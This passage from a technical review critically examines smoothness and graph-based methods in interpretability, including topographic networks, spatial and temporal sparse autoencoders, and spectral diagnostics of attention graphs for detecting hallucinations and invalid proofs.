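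Rathi and colleagues measured the maps by comparing each unit's responses to verbs and nouns and computing Moran's I, which is near 1 when neighbours have similar values and near 0 when values are scattered at random. The topographic model scored 0.48, and a model trained without the spatial loss scored 0.11. The second model's units were in arbitrary positions, so the gap again combines the effect of sorting the units with any change in the units themselves. When they blurred the activations to imitate the coarse resolution of a brain scan, the scores rose to 0.81 and 0.60, so most of the apparent organisation in the second model came from the blur.

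A layer can also have high clustering but weak selectivity. *Topoformer* (2025) describes language models that restrict which units connect and are trained without a smoothness loss. Rathi and colleagues tested an earlier release on the same verbs and nouns. Its clustering score was 0.66 before any blurring, higher than their own model's, but only about 11 per cent of its units distinguished verbs from nouns with statistical significance. A map may be smooth because neighbours share a weak or irrelevant signal.

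Effective dimensionality can help separate sorting from changes in the neurons themselves, because reordering the neurons doesn't affect it. It is defined as (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the activations, and is high when neurons vary independently and low when they vary together. In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) trained image and language models with a loss that makes each layer's weights resemble a blurred copy of themselves on the grid. Smoother models had lower effective dimensionality, and accuracy did not explain the difference. The loss therefore changed what the neurons represented as well as where they sat on the grid. This doesn't show that the neurons formed modules, since a layer can lose dimensions simply by becoming redundant.

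The choice between penalising weights and penalising activations also matters. *Beyond topography* (2025) compares the two in convolutional networks and finds that making neighbours' weights similar gives smoother activation maps than making their activations similar. One plausible reason is that neurons with the same incoming weights respond alike to every input, while activations can match on the training data alone. (Another kind of penalty acts on the Laplacian eigenvalues of the weight graph, and belongs with methods for partitioning trained networks.)

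The cost in performance varies widely:

| Method | What the penalty acts on | Performance with the penalty, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Length of connections | MNIST accuracy 98.0%, against 98.5% |
| Soligo and colleagues | Length of connections | Average reward 0.8% to 12.5% lower when modules first appear |
| Margalit and colleagues | Correlations between units | Image accuracy 43.9%, against 48.5% |
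| Rathi and colleagues | Correlations between units | 71%, against 76%, on a grammar test; 68%, against 65%, on a set of language tasks |
| Deb and colleagues | Blurriness of weights on the grid | Image accuracy down 25% at the strongest setting for one network |

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest model in this line. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an existing model that processes video, sound and text, and placed units from all its layers on one continuous sheet. Learned linear projections connect the layers to the sheet, so a unit on the sheet can be a mixture of a layer's original neurons. On a test that combines images, sound and text, the model scored 43.8 per cent, almost the same as the 43.7 per cent for a version fine-tuned without the spatial loss.

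The model, called Topo-Omni, developed clusters selective for faces, scenes, speech and other categories. AlKhamissi and colleagues then suppressed the 10 per cent of units in the vision part that were most selective for faces. Face identification fell almost to zero, while accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects stayed largely intact. Suppressing units selective for those other categories had little effect on face identification. When the researchers stimulated 15 per cent of the face-selective units, the model's output indicated a face for nearly every input.

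This is strong evidence that the face units form a functional module. But the units were chosen by their response to faces, and the paper notes that the same procedure allows similar ablations in models without any spatial layout. The version without the spatial loss also matched human response profiles about equally well. The layout adds a compact target, which is valuable for simulating brain stimulation. To test whether the cluster itself matters, one could suppress face-selective units inside it and, separately, an equal number of equally selective units scattered elsewhere on the sheet. If the damage were the same, selectivity rather than position would explain the result.

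## Smoothness priors in sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also add a smoothness penalty to the tool they use to study a network, without changing the network itself. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often give patchy results on image models. A feature for grass may be active on some parts of a lawn and inactive on others, where different features are active instead. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the standard training objective, which treats the features of neighbouring parts of an image as independent because it includes no link between them.

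### The assumption in the standard objective

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, here a 16 × 16 grid, and computes an activation vector for each. Let hᵢ be the activations of patch i, zᵢ its code (the list of feature values) and D the dictionary, with one feature direction per row. An SAE learns D and an encoder that predicts zᵢ from hᵢ, so as to minimise

sum over patches of ‖hᵢ − zᵢD‖² + λR(zᵢ)

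where R is a penalty on codes with many active features, often the sum of absolute values.

This objective can be derived as a statistical estimate. Suppose that each activation is zᵢD plus Gaussian noise, and that before seeing any data we give a set of codes Z a probability proportional to exp(−λR(Z)). The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the set of codes that is most probable given the activations. Finding it means minimising the negative logarithm of that probability, which is a squared error (from the noise) plus the penalty (from the prior), up to constants. Since the penalty is a sum over patches, and the exponential of a sum is a product, the prior is

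p(z₁, z₂, …) = p(z₁) × p(z₂) × …

This is the definition of independence. Lubana, Rager and colleagues first made the argument for text tokens in *Priors in Time* (2025), and Mencattini and colleagues applied it to patches.

Shuffling the patches together with their codes therefore leaves the objective unchanged. In the previous section, a similar symmetry meant that a layer could be made smooth just by reordering its neurons. Here the image fixes the position of every patch, so the codes can't be made smooth by reordering.

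Treating patches as independent is a fairly mild assumption. It does not push the codes of neighbouring patches apart, and if two adjacent patches have nearly the same activations, the encoder will usually give them similar codes. The transformer has also already mixed information between patches. But when two sets of features fit a patch about equally well, the standard objective does not favour the set that also fits its neighbours. Such cases matter because an SAE has a cut-off, so a small change in activation can switch a feature off entirely.

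Mencattini and colleagues tested whether neighbouring patches carry useful information in DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. A patch's neighbours explained more of its activation than equally many random patches from the same image, a comparison that controls for content the whole image shares. The graph's edges come from the image layout and the signal comes from the network, so this smoothness was not built into the graph.

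### Spatial-SAE

One remedy is to connect neighbouring patches in a graph and add the Dirichlet energy of the codes to the objective. On a grid where each patch has four neighbours, consider a feature with value 1 on a square of n × n patches and 0 elsewhere. The square's border crosses 4n edges, so the feature's energy is 4n, or 4/n per active patch. An object that fills a single patch has an energy of 4, while a region of 8 × 8 patches has an energy of 0.5 per patch. A strong penalty would therefore remove small objects first, and it would also blur the borders of large ones.

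Mencattini and colleagues avoid this by writing the codes as a sum of two parts, Z = S + R, where S is smooth and R is local. Their method, Spatial-SAE, minimises

½‖H − (S + R)D‖² + λ₁‖S‖₁ + λ₂‖R‖₁ + (μ/2)[Tr(S'LS) + Tr(R'(κI − L)R)]

Here H holds the activations of all the patches, L is the Laplacian of the patch graph and κ is its largest eigenvalue. Tr(S'LS) is the Dirichlet energy of each feature's map, summed over features. The last term penalizes smoothness in R. A graph Fourier mode with eigenvalue λ has a penalty of λ in the smooth part S and κ − λ in the local part R, so slow patterns are penalized less in S and fast ones less in R. On the two-triangle graph of the first section, where κ is 3.14, the block signal (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) has a penalty of 0.4 in the smooth part and 18.4 in the local part. For the alternating signal, the penalties are 16.4 and 2.4.

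Optimising this objective also gives a MAP estimate under a prior in which neighbouring smooth codes tend to agree and neighbouring local codes tend to differ. The graph makes the objective depend on how the patches are arranged. On a square grid, only rearrangements that rotate or reflect the whole grid always leave the objective unchanged.

The encoder's design also builds in some smoothness. It computes a patch's smooth code with an attention layer that receives only the surrounding patches. It then subtracts what the smooth code explains and passes the remainder to a second encoder, which produces the local code. The two codes use separate parts of the dictionary. One of the final models had 2,688 smooth features, with 14 active per patch, and 384 local features, with 2 active per patch.

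### A synthetic test that suits the method

Measuring whether an SAE finds the right concepts requires data with known concepts. Mencattini and colleagues generated such data on a 16 × 16 grid, in 60 settings with five random seeds each. They report that Spatial-SAE recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 cases, on average over four sparsifiers, the rules that decide which features stay active. It did better in every comparison with TopK, which keeps the k largest values, and with BatchTopK, which applies the cut-off across a batch. It did better in 99 per cent of comparisons with JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature, and in 86 per cent with ReLU and a penalty on absolute values. It reconstructed the activations more accurately in every case with JumpReLU, but less accurately in every case with the other three sparsifiers.

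The researchers deliberately did not sample the data from their own prior, since a method derived from that prior would be expected to do best on such data. The data they used are still very favourable to the method. The generator creates each smooth concept by passing random noise through (I + τL)⁻¹, the low-pass filter from the first section, and then setting the lower values to zero. The local concepts occupy alternating squares in a chessboard pattern, so no two adjacent patches are active. This is close to the fastest-varying pattern that a grid allows, which is what the penalty on R favours, but local features such as a lamp post or the edge of a table look nothing like it.

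In the synthetic experiments, Spatial-SAE also had more information than the ordinary SAE, because it received the smooth and local parts of the data separately rather than only their sum. A version with the separate parts but no smoothness penalty already beat the ordinary SAE in 98 to 99 per cent of 159 configurations. Adding the penalty to this version, at the strength used for the headline result, improved the recovery scores in 80 to 85 per cent of configurations. A weaker penalty improved them in 91 to 96 per cent, and a stronger one in 64 to 79 per cent.

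A badly chosen penalty can make features mix concepts more. In tests that varied the number of active features and the sizes of the activation vector and dictionary, the strongest penalty did this in 49 per cent of configurations, compared with the same model without it. No experiment trained the method on a wrong or shuffled graph. The generator would have allowed a simple version of that test, because at τ = 0 its smooth concepts are no more likely to occur in adjacent patches than in distant ones, but the smallest τ tested was 4.

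### Results on photographs

Activations from a real network are a better test because they were not generated to suit the method. Mencattini and colleagues trained SAEs on DINOv2's activations for ADE20K, a set of photographs in which people have labelled every pixel as wall, sky, car and so on. For each class, they found the feature whose active patches best matched the labelled ones. They scored the match by F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly included patches, and divided it by the F1 of a linear classifier trained directly on the activations. With 16 active features per patch and the TopK rule, this concept score rose from 57.5 to 65.4 per cent. It rose by 4 to 5 points with the other three rules.

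A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also rated the features without knowing which method had produced them. For each feature, it looked at the seven images with the strongest activation and judged how well the active region covered one object and whether the object stayed the same across them. Both ratings improved for all four sparsifiers. The researchers then tested on a second labelled dataset, COCO-Stuff, using all the settings they had chosen on ADE20K. The concept score still rose by 1.4 to 7.1 points, so the gain does not come from tuning to one dataset.

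Spatial-SAE reconstructs activations much less accurately than an ordinary SAE. With TopK and 16 active features, it reproduces 52.4 per cent of the variance, compared with 70.4 per cent for the ordinary SAE. The gap is widest for fast variation over the patch grid, at 37 percentage points, but is still 11 points for the slowest. Mencattini and colleagues argue that some loss is expected because, with a fixed number of active features, a dictionary that mixes concepts can reconstruct better than one that separates them. They also find that ordinary SAE codes contain over four times as much of the fastest variation as the human labels do. But the labels are solid regions with one value inside and another outside, so they omit texture, shading and the parts of an object, all of which the network may need.

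The comparison looks different if we hold reconstruction fixed. The researchers repeated the TopK experiment with different numbers of active features (all scores are percentages):

| Active features per patch | Ordinary SAE: variance reproduced | Ordinary SAE: concept score | Spatial-SAE: variance reproduced | Spatial-SAE: concept score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 45.1 | 67.0 |
| 16 | 70.4 | 57.5 | 52.4 | 65.4 |
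| 64 | 83.3 | 52.6 | 61.1 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 91.2 | 48.0 | 69.1 | 57.3 |

Spatial-SAE needs 64 active features to reproduce as much variance as the ordinary SAE does with 8, and its concept score is then 3 points higher. When both reproduce about 70 per cent of the variance, it has no advantage. Much of the improvement therefore comes from sacrificing reconstruction for features that match labelled regions. The ordinary SAE could not achieve the same improvement this way, since its concept score never exceeded 58.0 at any setting. Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends on what the discarded variance does in the network, which one could test by feeding the reconstructed activations back into the model and measuring how much its performance drops.

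Other experiments isolate the penalty's effect. In a two-part model whose smooth code came from the patch itself, adding a weak penalty raised the concept score by a median of 6.5 points and lowered the reproduced variance by 5.5. A penalty 100 times as strong made the model useless for finding concepts, yet it raised region coherence, which measures how much more alike codes are within a labelled region than across regions. Coherence also rose in the main comparison, from 15.5 to 25.9 with TopK, but this is weak evidence of better features because coherence can rise even when the model becomes useless for finding concepts.

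Smoothing the whole code did less harm than the argument about small objects suggests. At its best setting, it reached a concept score of 66.0 per cent, well above the ordinary SAE, while the best two-part model reached 71.0 per cent. At the weak penalty chosen for the final models, the two-part version scored higher in all 14 matched comparisons, by 6 points on average.

Fragmentation may have other causes too. Lubana and colleagues prove that if activations vary locally in at least as many dimensions as the SAE has active features, an accurate SAE must use different features even for some nearby points. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) attribute fragmentation to the assumption that each concept is a single direction. A rabbit's face, for example, may occupy a small region of activation space, with the nose and eyes in different parts of it. They group directions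 into blocks that activate together, and they too derive their prior as a MAP estimate. On synthetic data built from such regions, their method recovered 93 to 97 per cent of each concept's variance, compared with 53 per cent for an ordinary SAE.

Each prior does well on data with the structure it assumes, but a valid derivation doesn't establish which structure a real network has. Fel and colleagues add a test that needs no human labels, which compares the total description length of the activations. On DINOv3, a later model in the same family, blocks gave a shorter description than single directions did. The same measure would be a useful check on Spatial-SAE because it penalizes both active features and reconstruction error.

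### Time in language models

In a text, a token's natural neighbours are the tokens just before and after it. The design of an ordinary SAE assumes that neighbouring tokens are independent and that about the same number of features are active at every position. Lubana and colleagues found that neither assumption fits the language models they studied. The activations varied in more dimensions as a text went on, and up to 80 per cent of a token's activation lay in the space spanned by the activations of the previous 500 tokens. Some of that overlap would occur by chance, since activations in Gemma-2-2B, one of the models studied, have 2,304 dimensions, and 500 random directions would capture about 22 per cent of a random vector.

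Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation in two, as Spatial-SAE does. An attention layer computes the predictable part from the codes of earlier tokens, and an SAE encodes the novel part that remains. The method uses no Laplacian and links each token only to earlier ones, which suits a language model better than a symmetric graph does. Its reconstruction error was about the same as that of the best ordinary SAE, but the predictable part may use any number of features, so the two methods are not equally sparse.

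The predictable codes closely matched the slowly changing part of the activations, with a similarity of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for ordinary SAEs. Averages over earlier tokens tend to change slowly whatever the text, so the architecture probably explains some of this similarity. Better evidence comes from an intervention in which the model read a random walk on a small graph whose nodes were ordinary words, and the researchers replaced its representation of the last word with that of another node. The next-word predictions shifted as the graph implied for four of nine nodes with predictable codes, and for none with any other type of code.

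Lubana and colleagues state that their method still assumes independence for the novel part. The method also worked less well deep in the network. About four fifths of the way through a Llama model, the predictable part no longer dominated, and they suggest that the ordinary SAE's assumption may be correct at that depth. A single smoothness prior may therefore not suit every layer.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, come closer to a smoothness penalty. They require only 20 per cent of the features to be similar on adjacent tokens and leave the others free to follow grammar and individual words. A plain penalty on differences would be lowest if those features never changed. Their loss therefore rewards codes that are more similar to the previous token's code than to codes from other texts. In tests on exam questions, simple classifiers identified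 a question's subject more accurately from these codes than from ordinary SAE codes, with little or no loss of accuracy on parts of speech. The classifiers could also identify which question a token came from, but the loss rewards almost exactly that. The subject result is more informative because nothing in training indicated which questions shared a subject.

### Graphs estimated from activations

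The nodes so far have been patches or tokens, which are places in the input. Smoothness over them says nothing about whether nearby parts of the network have similar functions. Yeon, Cinus and colleagues, in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, use a graph whose nodes are neurons, with edges based on co-activation. The direction of an SAE feature has one entry per neuron, so it is a signal on this graph. Their method, GSAE, smooths these directions, which gives neurons that are often active together similar weights in a feature. (Other methods leave the features as they are and group them after training.)

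The method aims to make a language model refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. While the model runs, a controller with two gates adds the learned directions to the model's activations. On Llama-3-8B, Yeon and colleagues found that adding the graph term to an otherwise identical method improved their measure of selective refusal by 20.1 points on JailbreakBench and 16.8 on HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. These large gains in behaviour don't show that the features are easier to interpret, or that strongly connected neurons form a module.

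A patch grid is known in advance and is the same for every image, but a co-activation graph comes from the network's activations. An SAE trained on the same activations will therefore tend to give neighbouring neurons similar weights even without a penalty. If the graph contains accidental links, perhaps because the text sample was small or dominated by one topic, smoothing will copy them into the features, much as Graph Spectral Regularization could reinforce the edges of its learned graph.

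The derivation of Spatial-SAE takes the graph as given, so it cannot show whether the graph connects the right patches or neurons. As Mencattini and colleagues note, it holds for any symmetric, non-negative weights, including weights based on attention or on the similarity of activations. Retraining with the graph's nodes shuffled would test the graph directly, because shuffling keeps all its eigenvalues and degrees but connects the wrong patches or neurons. If most of the gain remained, it would come from regularisation in general. For a co-activation graph, it would also help to estimate the edges on one set of texts and train the SAE on another, so that chance co-activations in the first set are not mistaken for structure in the second.

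## Treating attention as a graph and hidden states as signals on it

Attention weights link the tokens of a text, so a researcher can build a graph from a language model without training anything. The nodes are tokens, the edges are attention weights, and the signal is the hidden state, the residual-stream vector of each token at a given layer. Unlike a grid of image patches, this graph differs for every text and every layer. Researchers have used it mainly for diagnosis, reducing the graph and the signal to a few numbers and checking whether these differ between, for example, valid and invalid proofs.

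### From attention weights to graph modes

Noël (2026), in *Geometry of Reason*, analyses each layer in four steps:

1. Take the attention matrix A of each head. Entry (i, j) is token i's attention weight on token j, and every row sums to 1.
2. Make each matrix symmetric by replacing A with (A + A')/2.
3. Average over the heads to get W, and form the Laplacian L = D − W.
4. Project the hidden states onto the graph Fourier modes. If X has one row per token and the columns of U are the modes, the result is U'X, with one row per mode.

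The share pₘ of the signal's energy in mode m is the squared length of row m divided by the total over all rows. (Energy means squared length here, not the Dirichlet energy.) The high-frequency energy ratio (HFER) is the sum of pₘ over the higher-frequency half of the modes. Spectral entropy is −Σ pₘ ln pₘ, which is zero when one mode holds all the energy and highest when all modes hold equal shares. Its exponential is the effective number of modes.

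As an example, suppose that four tokens have this attention matrix:

```
1.0   0     0     0
0.6   0.4   0     0
0.2   0.1   0.7   0
0.1   0.2   0.6   0.1
```

The zeros above the diagonal are there because a token never draws on later ones. The second step halves each weight below the diagonal and copies it above, so tokens 3 and 4 get an edge of 0.3. The diagonal cancels in D − W. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, and the modes, before scaling, are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but one number per token is enough to compute the diagnostics:

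| Signal | Share of energy in each mode | HFER | Spectral entropy | Effective number of modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 1, 1) | 0.80, 0.20, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| (3, 1, 3, 1) | 0.80, 0, 0.20, 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 4 |
| (5, 3, 5, 3) | 0.94, 0, 0.06, 0 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 1.25 |

The first two signals have the same entropy because entropy ignores which modes hold the energy. The last signal is the second with 2 added to every token's value. This leaves the differences between tokens unchanged but lowers the HFER from 0.20 to 0.06, because the constant mode counts towards the total energy. A low HFER can therefore mean either that linked tokens have similar hidden states or that all tokens share a large common component.

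The graph and the signal also depend on each other. A layer computes its attention weights from the hidden states, and attention then mixes information between the tokens it links. This alone may produce some smoothness.

### Early work on hallucinations and grammar

Several earlier studies looked for signs of hallucination, the production of fluent but false text. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used only the graph. They trained a classifier on the largest Laplacian eigenvalues of the attention maps. It consistently did best among the methods they tested and was stable across prompts and sampling temperatures. *MMD-Flagger* (2025) reused the method and describes it as keeping a separate set of eigenvalues for every head in every layer. With ten eigenvalues per head, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads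 would yield 10,240 numbers per text. A classifier with that many inputs can be accurate without making it easy to see what went wrong.

Noël (2025), in *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, added the hidden states and reduced each layer to a few diagnostics. On three small models of the GPT-2 family, statements such as "Two plus two equals seven" raised the final HFER from about 0.13 to 0.21. Other factual errors left most diagnostics within their normal range but slightly raised the Fiedler value. A detector based on the final layer's Fiedler value classified 88.75 per cent of 80 statements correctly, compared with 75 per cent for perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. Fifty of the statements were factual, so answering "factual" every time would have scored 62.5 per cent. The detector also used a threshold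 tuned for each subject domain, which risks overfitting with only 80 statements.

The effect reversed in newer models. For factual errors, the average Fiedler value rose from 0.77 to 0.81 in GPT-2, but fell from 0.76 to 0.73 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.80 to 0.20 in Qwen2.5-7B. Noël interprets the rise as the model imposing too much coherence on a false statement. That interpretation does not explain the results in the newer models, where false statements came with a less connected graph.

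A third study, *Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers* (Noël, 2025), compared the Fiedler value for active and passive sentences in 20 languages and three models. In Phi-3-Mini, the passive lowered the value in layers 2 to 5 by 0.446 for English and 0.134 for French, and changed it by at most about 0.02 for the other languages. Across languages, this change correlated at −0.976 with a change in how well the model predicted the sentences, but English is so far from the other languages that it could produce most of this correlation by itself. The study also tested whether the size of the effect depends on how finely the tokenizer splits words. The ordinary correlations were 0.51, −0.44 and 0.29 for the three models, but the rank correlations, which limit the influence of outliers, had the opposite sign for all three.

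### Valid and invalid proofs

*Geometry of Reason* is the most ambitious study in this line. Noël gave seven open models (0.5 to 8 billion parameters) 454 proofs of competition problems, written for the proof checker Lean. The models only read the proofs, so the experiment measures how a model processes a valid or invalid argument, not whether the model itself reasons validly.

Valid proofs generally had a lower HFER. At layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the average was 0.170 for valid proofs and 0.333 for invalid ones. The paper reports these differences as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A d of 0.8 is large by convention, and the best diagnostic for each model had a d between 2.09 and 3.30. A single threshold, chosen on the full dataset, classified about 86 to 96 per cent of proofs correctly.

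Noël also used stricter tests. In nested cross-validation, he chose the diagnostic, layer and threshold on one part of the data and measured accuracy on another, which gave 82.8 to 85.9 per cent. With a single test set of about 90 proofs, accuracy was 73.6 to 83.5 per cent. Always answering "invalid" would score about 57 per cent. These tests guard against overfitting but cannot remove a bias present throughout the dataset.

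The proofs had such a bias, because people had written all 154 of the originally valid ones and models had written all 300 invalid ones. Noël later relabelled between 33 and 51 of the model-written proofs as valid, depending on which model processed them, because Lean had rejected them for technical reasons such as a timeout. Even with the new labels, a classifier that detected only whether a person had written the proof would be right 89 to 93 per cent of the time, which is higher than the spectral method's cross-validated accuracy.

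The relabelling is also a problem because the method itself selected which proofs to re-examine. Noël examined proofs that the method classified as valid but Lean rejected, and found most of them mathematically sound, including a one-line proof that 2003 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 11. The abstract also reports a manual audit of 51 proofs with good agreement, but a sound proof that both Lean and the method rejected would have stayed "invalid". The corrected dataset has 205 valid proofs for Llama-3.2-1B and 187 for Qwen2.5-7B, although a proof's validity cannot depend on which model processes it.

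Noël offers two replies to the authorship problem. One compares 16 relabelled proofs with 16 flawed ones, all written by models. Of the spectral diagnostics, only the final layer's Fiedler value separated the groups significantly (d = 1.30, p = 0.002). If the method's own classifications helped to select the 16 valid proofs, as the relabelling procedure suggests, even this difference is partly circular. Three simpler attention statistics, such as how concentrated the weights are, had separated the original groups with d between 1.36 and 1.76 but failed completely here, which shows how strongly authorship affects attention. Noël estimates that about half of the spectral signal reflects authorship, because d fell from 3.02 to 1.30. However, the 3.02 comes from the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B, while the 1.30 comes from the final layer.

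The other reply, a test on corrupted human proofs, is better. Noël took 40 human-written proofs and deleted steps or substituted wrong lemmas, which kept most of the human style. In the final layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the average HFER rose from 0.331 to 0.378 (d = 1.10), and all eight combinations of diagnostic and layer that Noël tested showed significant changes. In the main dataset, the averages at that layer were 0.332 for valid proofs and 0.450 for invalid ones, so the rise from corruption was about 40 per cent of that difference. The diagnostics are evidently still somewhat sensitive to damaged proofs when authorship is fixed. To show that the damage to the logic matters, one would also need to test harmless edits of similar size, such as renaming a variable or swapping two independent steps.

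The analysis also has to control for proof length, because the number of tokens affects every diagnostic. Noël divided the proofs into five groups by length and found accuracies of 87 to 100 per cent. High accuracy within a group is reassuring only if the group has enough valid and invalid proofs, since a group of almost entirely invalid proofs is easy to classify. The effect size fell from 6.69 to 1.31 as proofs got longer.

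Two details raise doubts about the calculations. Noël weights each head by its total attention and checks the results against equal weights. Every row of attention sums to 1, so each head's total is the number of tokens and the two weightings are identical. Noël acknowledges this but reports different effect sizes for them. The paper also defines a smoothness score, 1 − x'Lx/(λ‖x‖²), where λ is the largest eigenvalue. This score must lie between 0 and 1, but the reported averages include 1.012 and −0.144, so the code either computes something else or contains an error. The headline d of 3.30 uses this score.

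The results outside the main dataset are mixed. On informal solutions to mathematics problems, the largest effect was d = 0.78. Accuracy was 77.1 per cent, almost the same as the 76.6 per cent from always answering "invalid", but it was 68.4 per cent on a balanced subset, where guessing would score 50. In proof search, choosing among 16 attempts by their HFER improved the success rate by 4.4 to 6.6 per cent. Models write all the attempts, so authorship can't explain the gain. This may be the paper's most useful result, since a method can rank proofs well without measuring their logic directly.

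### Number sequences

Controlling the input exactly allows a cleaner test of the diagnostics. In *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave language models lists of three-digit numbers from ten families, with 20 sequences in each. One family repeated a single number. Eight came from the logistic map, which computes each value from the previous value x as rx(1 − x). Depending on r, the map repeats in a cycle of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 values, or is chaotic and never settles into a cycle. The tenth family tracked one variable of the Lorenz system, another chaotic process. These sequences raise no questions of authorship or correctness, and the families have a known order of complexity.

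The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and texts of 100 to 2,000 tokens, including the commas between numbers. The families separated as the context grew. Chaotic sequences had lower Fiedler values, higher HFER and a larger number of effective modes than constant and periodic ones. Among the periodic families, HFER rose with the period. Bao and colleagues normalised the Laplacian before computing the Fiedler value, which makes texts of different lengths easier to compare.

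The timing fits the idea that a model must see a cycle several times before treating it as a cycle. The Fiedler values for periods 32 and 64 at first fell along with those of the chaotic sequences. The period-32 values began to rise at about 300 tokens, after four or five cycles, and the period-64 values at about 400 tokens, after about three. Drawings of the final layer's graph showed a similar pattern. Chaotic sequences produced several tight clusters, each covering a stretch of neighbouring tokens, while the period-64 sequence produced only one, mostly within the first 128 tokens, which is the length of one cycle.

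A simple alternative explanation is that periodic sequences contain fewer distinct tokens, and identical tokens tend to have similar hidden states. Bao and colleagues tested this by shuffling the numbers in each sequence, which preserves token frequencies but destroys the order. The differences between families became much smaller on all three diagnostics, so token variety alone can't explain them. This null model suits the question it tests better than anything in the proof study does.

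The graph itself was less essential. The researchers computed how concentrated the attention weights were, without building a graph, and how quickly the hidden states varied along the text, without using attention. These simpler measures showed the same broad trends but separated the families less clearly. One difference favours the graph. The period-2 sequence had more fast variation along the text than any longer cycle because its numbers alternate at every step. It had less on the attention graph, presumably because attention links tokens at the same point in the cycle. One could test the graph's contribution more directly by keeping the hidden states and swapping in the graph from another text of the same length.

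The trends also appeared in the 1- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, Phi-4 and SmolLM3. They were weaker in the smallest model, and instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) blurred some of the finer distinctions. A preliminary comparison found that ordinary prose and computer code had lower Fiedler values, higher HFER and more effective modes than the number sequences. This makes it hard to interpret a high HFER as a sign of faulty reasoning, because United Nations documents and working code are more varied than random-looking numbers but no less coherent.

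### What an undirected graph leaves out

The original attention weights can be recovered after the matrix is made symmetric. In the four-token example, doubling the entries of W below the diagonal gives back the original attention matrix, because token order gives the direction of each edge. The diagnostics lose this direction because they ignore token order, so they would be the same if every token drew on later tokens instead of earlier ones.

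Two attention patterns that perform quite different operations can have the same Fiedler value after symmetrisation. In one pattern over three tokens, token 3 combines information from tokens 1 and 2 by putting a weight of 0.4 on each, while tokens 1 and 2 attend only to themselves. In another, tokens 2 and 3 each copy information from token 1 by putting a weight of 0.4 on it and the rest on themselves. Symmetrising either pattern gives a graph with two edges of weight 0.2 that meet at one node. The Laplacian eigenvalues are 0, 0.2 and 0.6, so the Fiedler value is 0.2 in both cases.

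Noël interprets a high Fiedler value as efficient flow of information across the text, but this can't be literally true for causal attention. Token 1 receives nothing from token 4, however well connected the undirected graph is. In the first three-token pattern, no information passes between tokens 1 and 2, although a path joins them through token 3.

There is still a good mathematical reason to symmetrise. The original four-token matrix is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries: 1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.1. These depend only on how strongly each token attends to itself, not on the links between tokens. A symmetric Laplacian has real eigenvalues and orthogonal modes, which HFER and spectral entropy require. Bao and colleagues suggest that future work use Laplacians designed for directed graphs. The voice study compared directed variants as a robustness check.

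Averaging over heads also hides structure. If one head links each token to its neighbour and another links pronouns to names, their average is a graph that matches neither head. A change in a single important head may barely affect the average. Binkowski and colleagues avoid these problems by keeping the heads separate, which produces many more numbers.

### Prediction and mechanism

The effects change direction across layers and models, which suggests that the diagnostic predicts whether a proof is valid without explaining why. *Geometry of Reason* describes one signature common to all its models, but in Llama-3.2-3B valid proofs had lower spectral entropy than invalid ones at layer 25 (1.82 against 2.45) and higher entropy at layer 27 (3.03 against 2.44). Valid proofs scored as smoother in the late layers of Phi-3.5 but less smooth in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier can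 work by learning the right direction for each layer, which an explanation would have to predict.

One version of the paper also interprets the errors in cognitive terms. On this reading, the model is confidently wrong about invalid proofs that look smooth, and valid proofs that look rough required effort from it. These two explanations cover every misclassification, so the misclassifications cannot test them. A separate measure of confidence, such as the probability the model assigns to the proof, could test them.

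The evidence from interventions is weak. According to the abstract of *Geometry of Reason*, ablation traces the signature to induction heads, which continue a pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of it and copying what came next. In one version of the paper, Noël set the queries of these heads to zero in Llama-3.1-8B, and the Fiedler value rose in layers 4 to 10. Noël calls this a loss of connectivity, but by the paper's own definition a higher value means a better connected graph. The intervention itself may also have caused the rise, because a head with zero queries spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, which tends to connect the graph regardless of what the head did before. The conference version omits the experiment and lists as a limitation that the method is diagnostic, not causal.

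Bao and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted the next number. Apart from the first two layers, skipping layer 14 or 15 hurt predictions on chaotic sequences the most. These layers are close to a local peak in HFER. Later layers mattered less even though their energy was still spread over many modes, so the match between a layer's spectrum and its importance is only partial. Skipping a layer also removes computations unrelated to the fast modes, and Bao and colleagues make no causal claim.

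They propose removing particular bands of modes from the hidden states instead. If removing the fast half impaired the prediction of chaotic sequences much more than removing a random set of directions with the same energy, then the fast modes would carry information that the model uses. The next step would be to find which heads write that information and which later layers read it. If both removals did equal damage, HFER might still be a useful warning sign, but the division into slow and fast modes would not correspond to anything in the model's computation.

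## Partitioning a trained network by its weights and correlations

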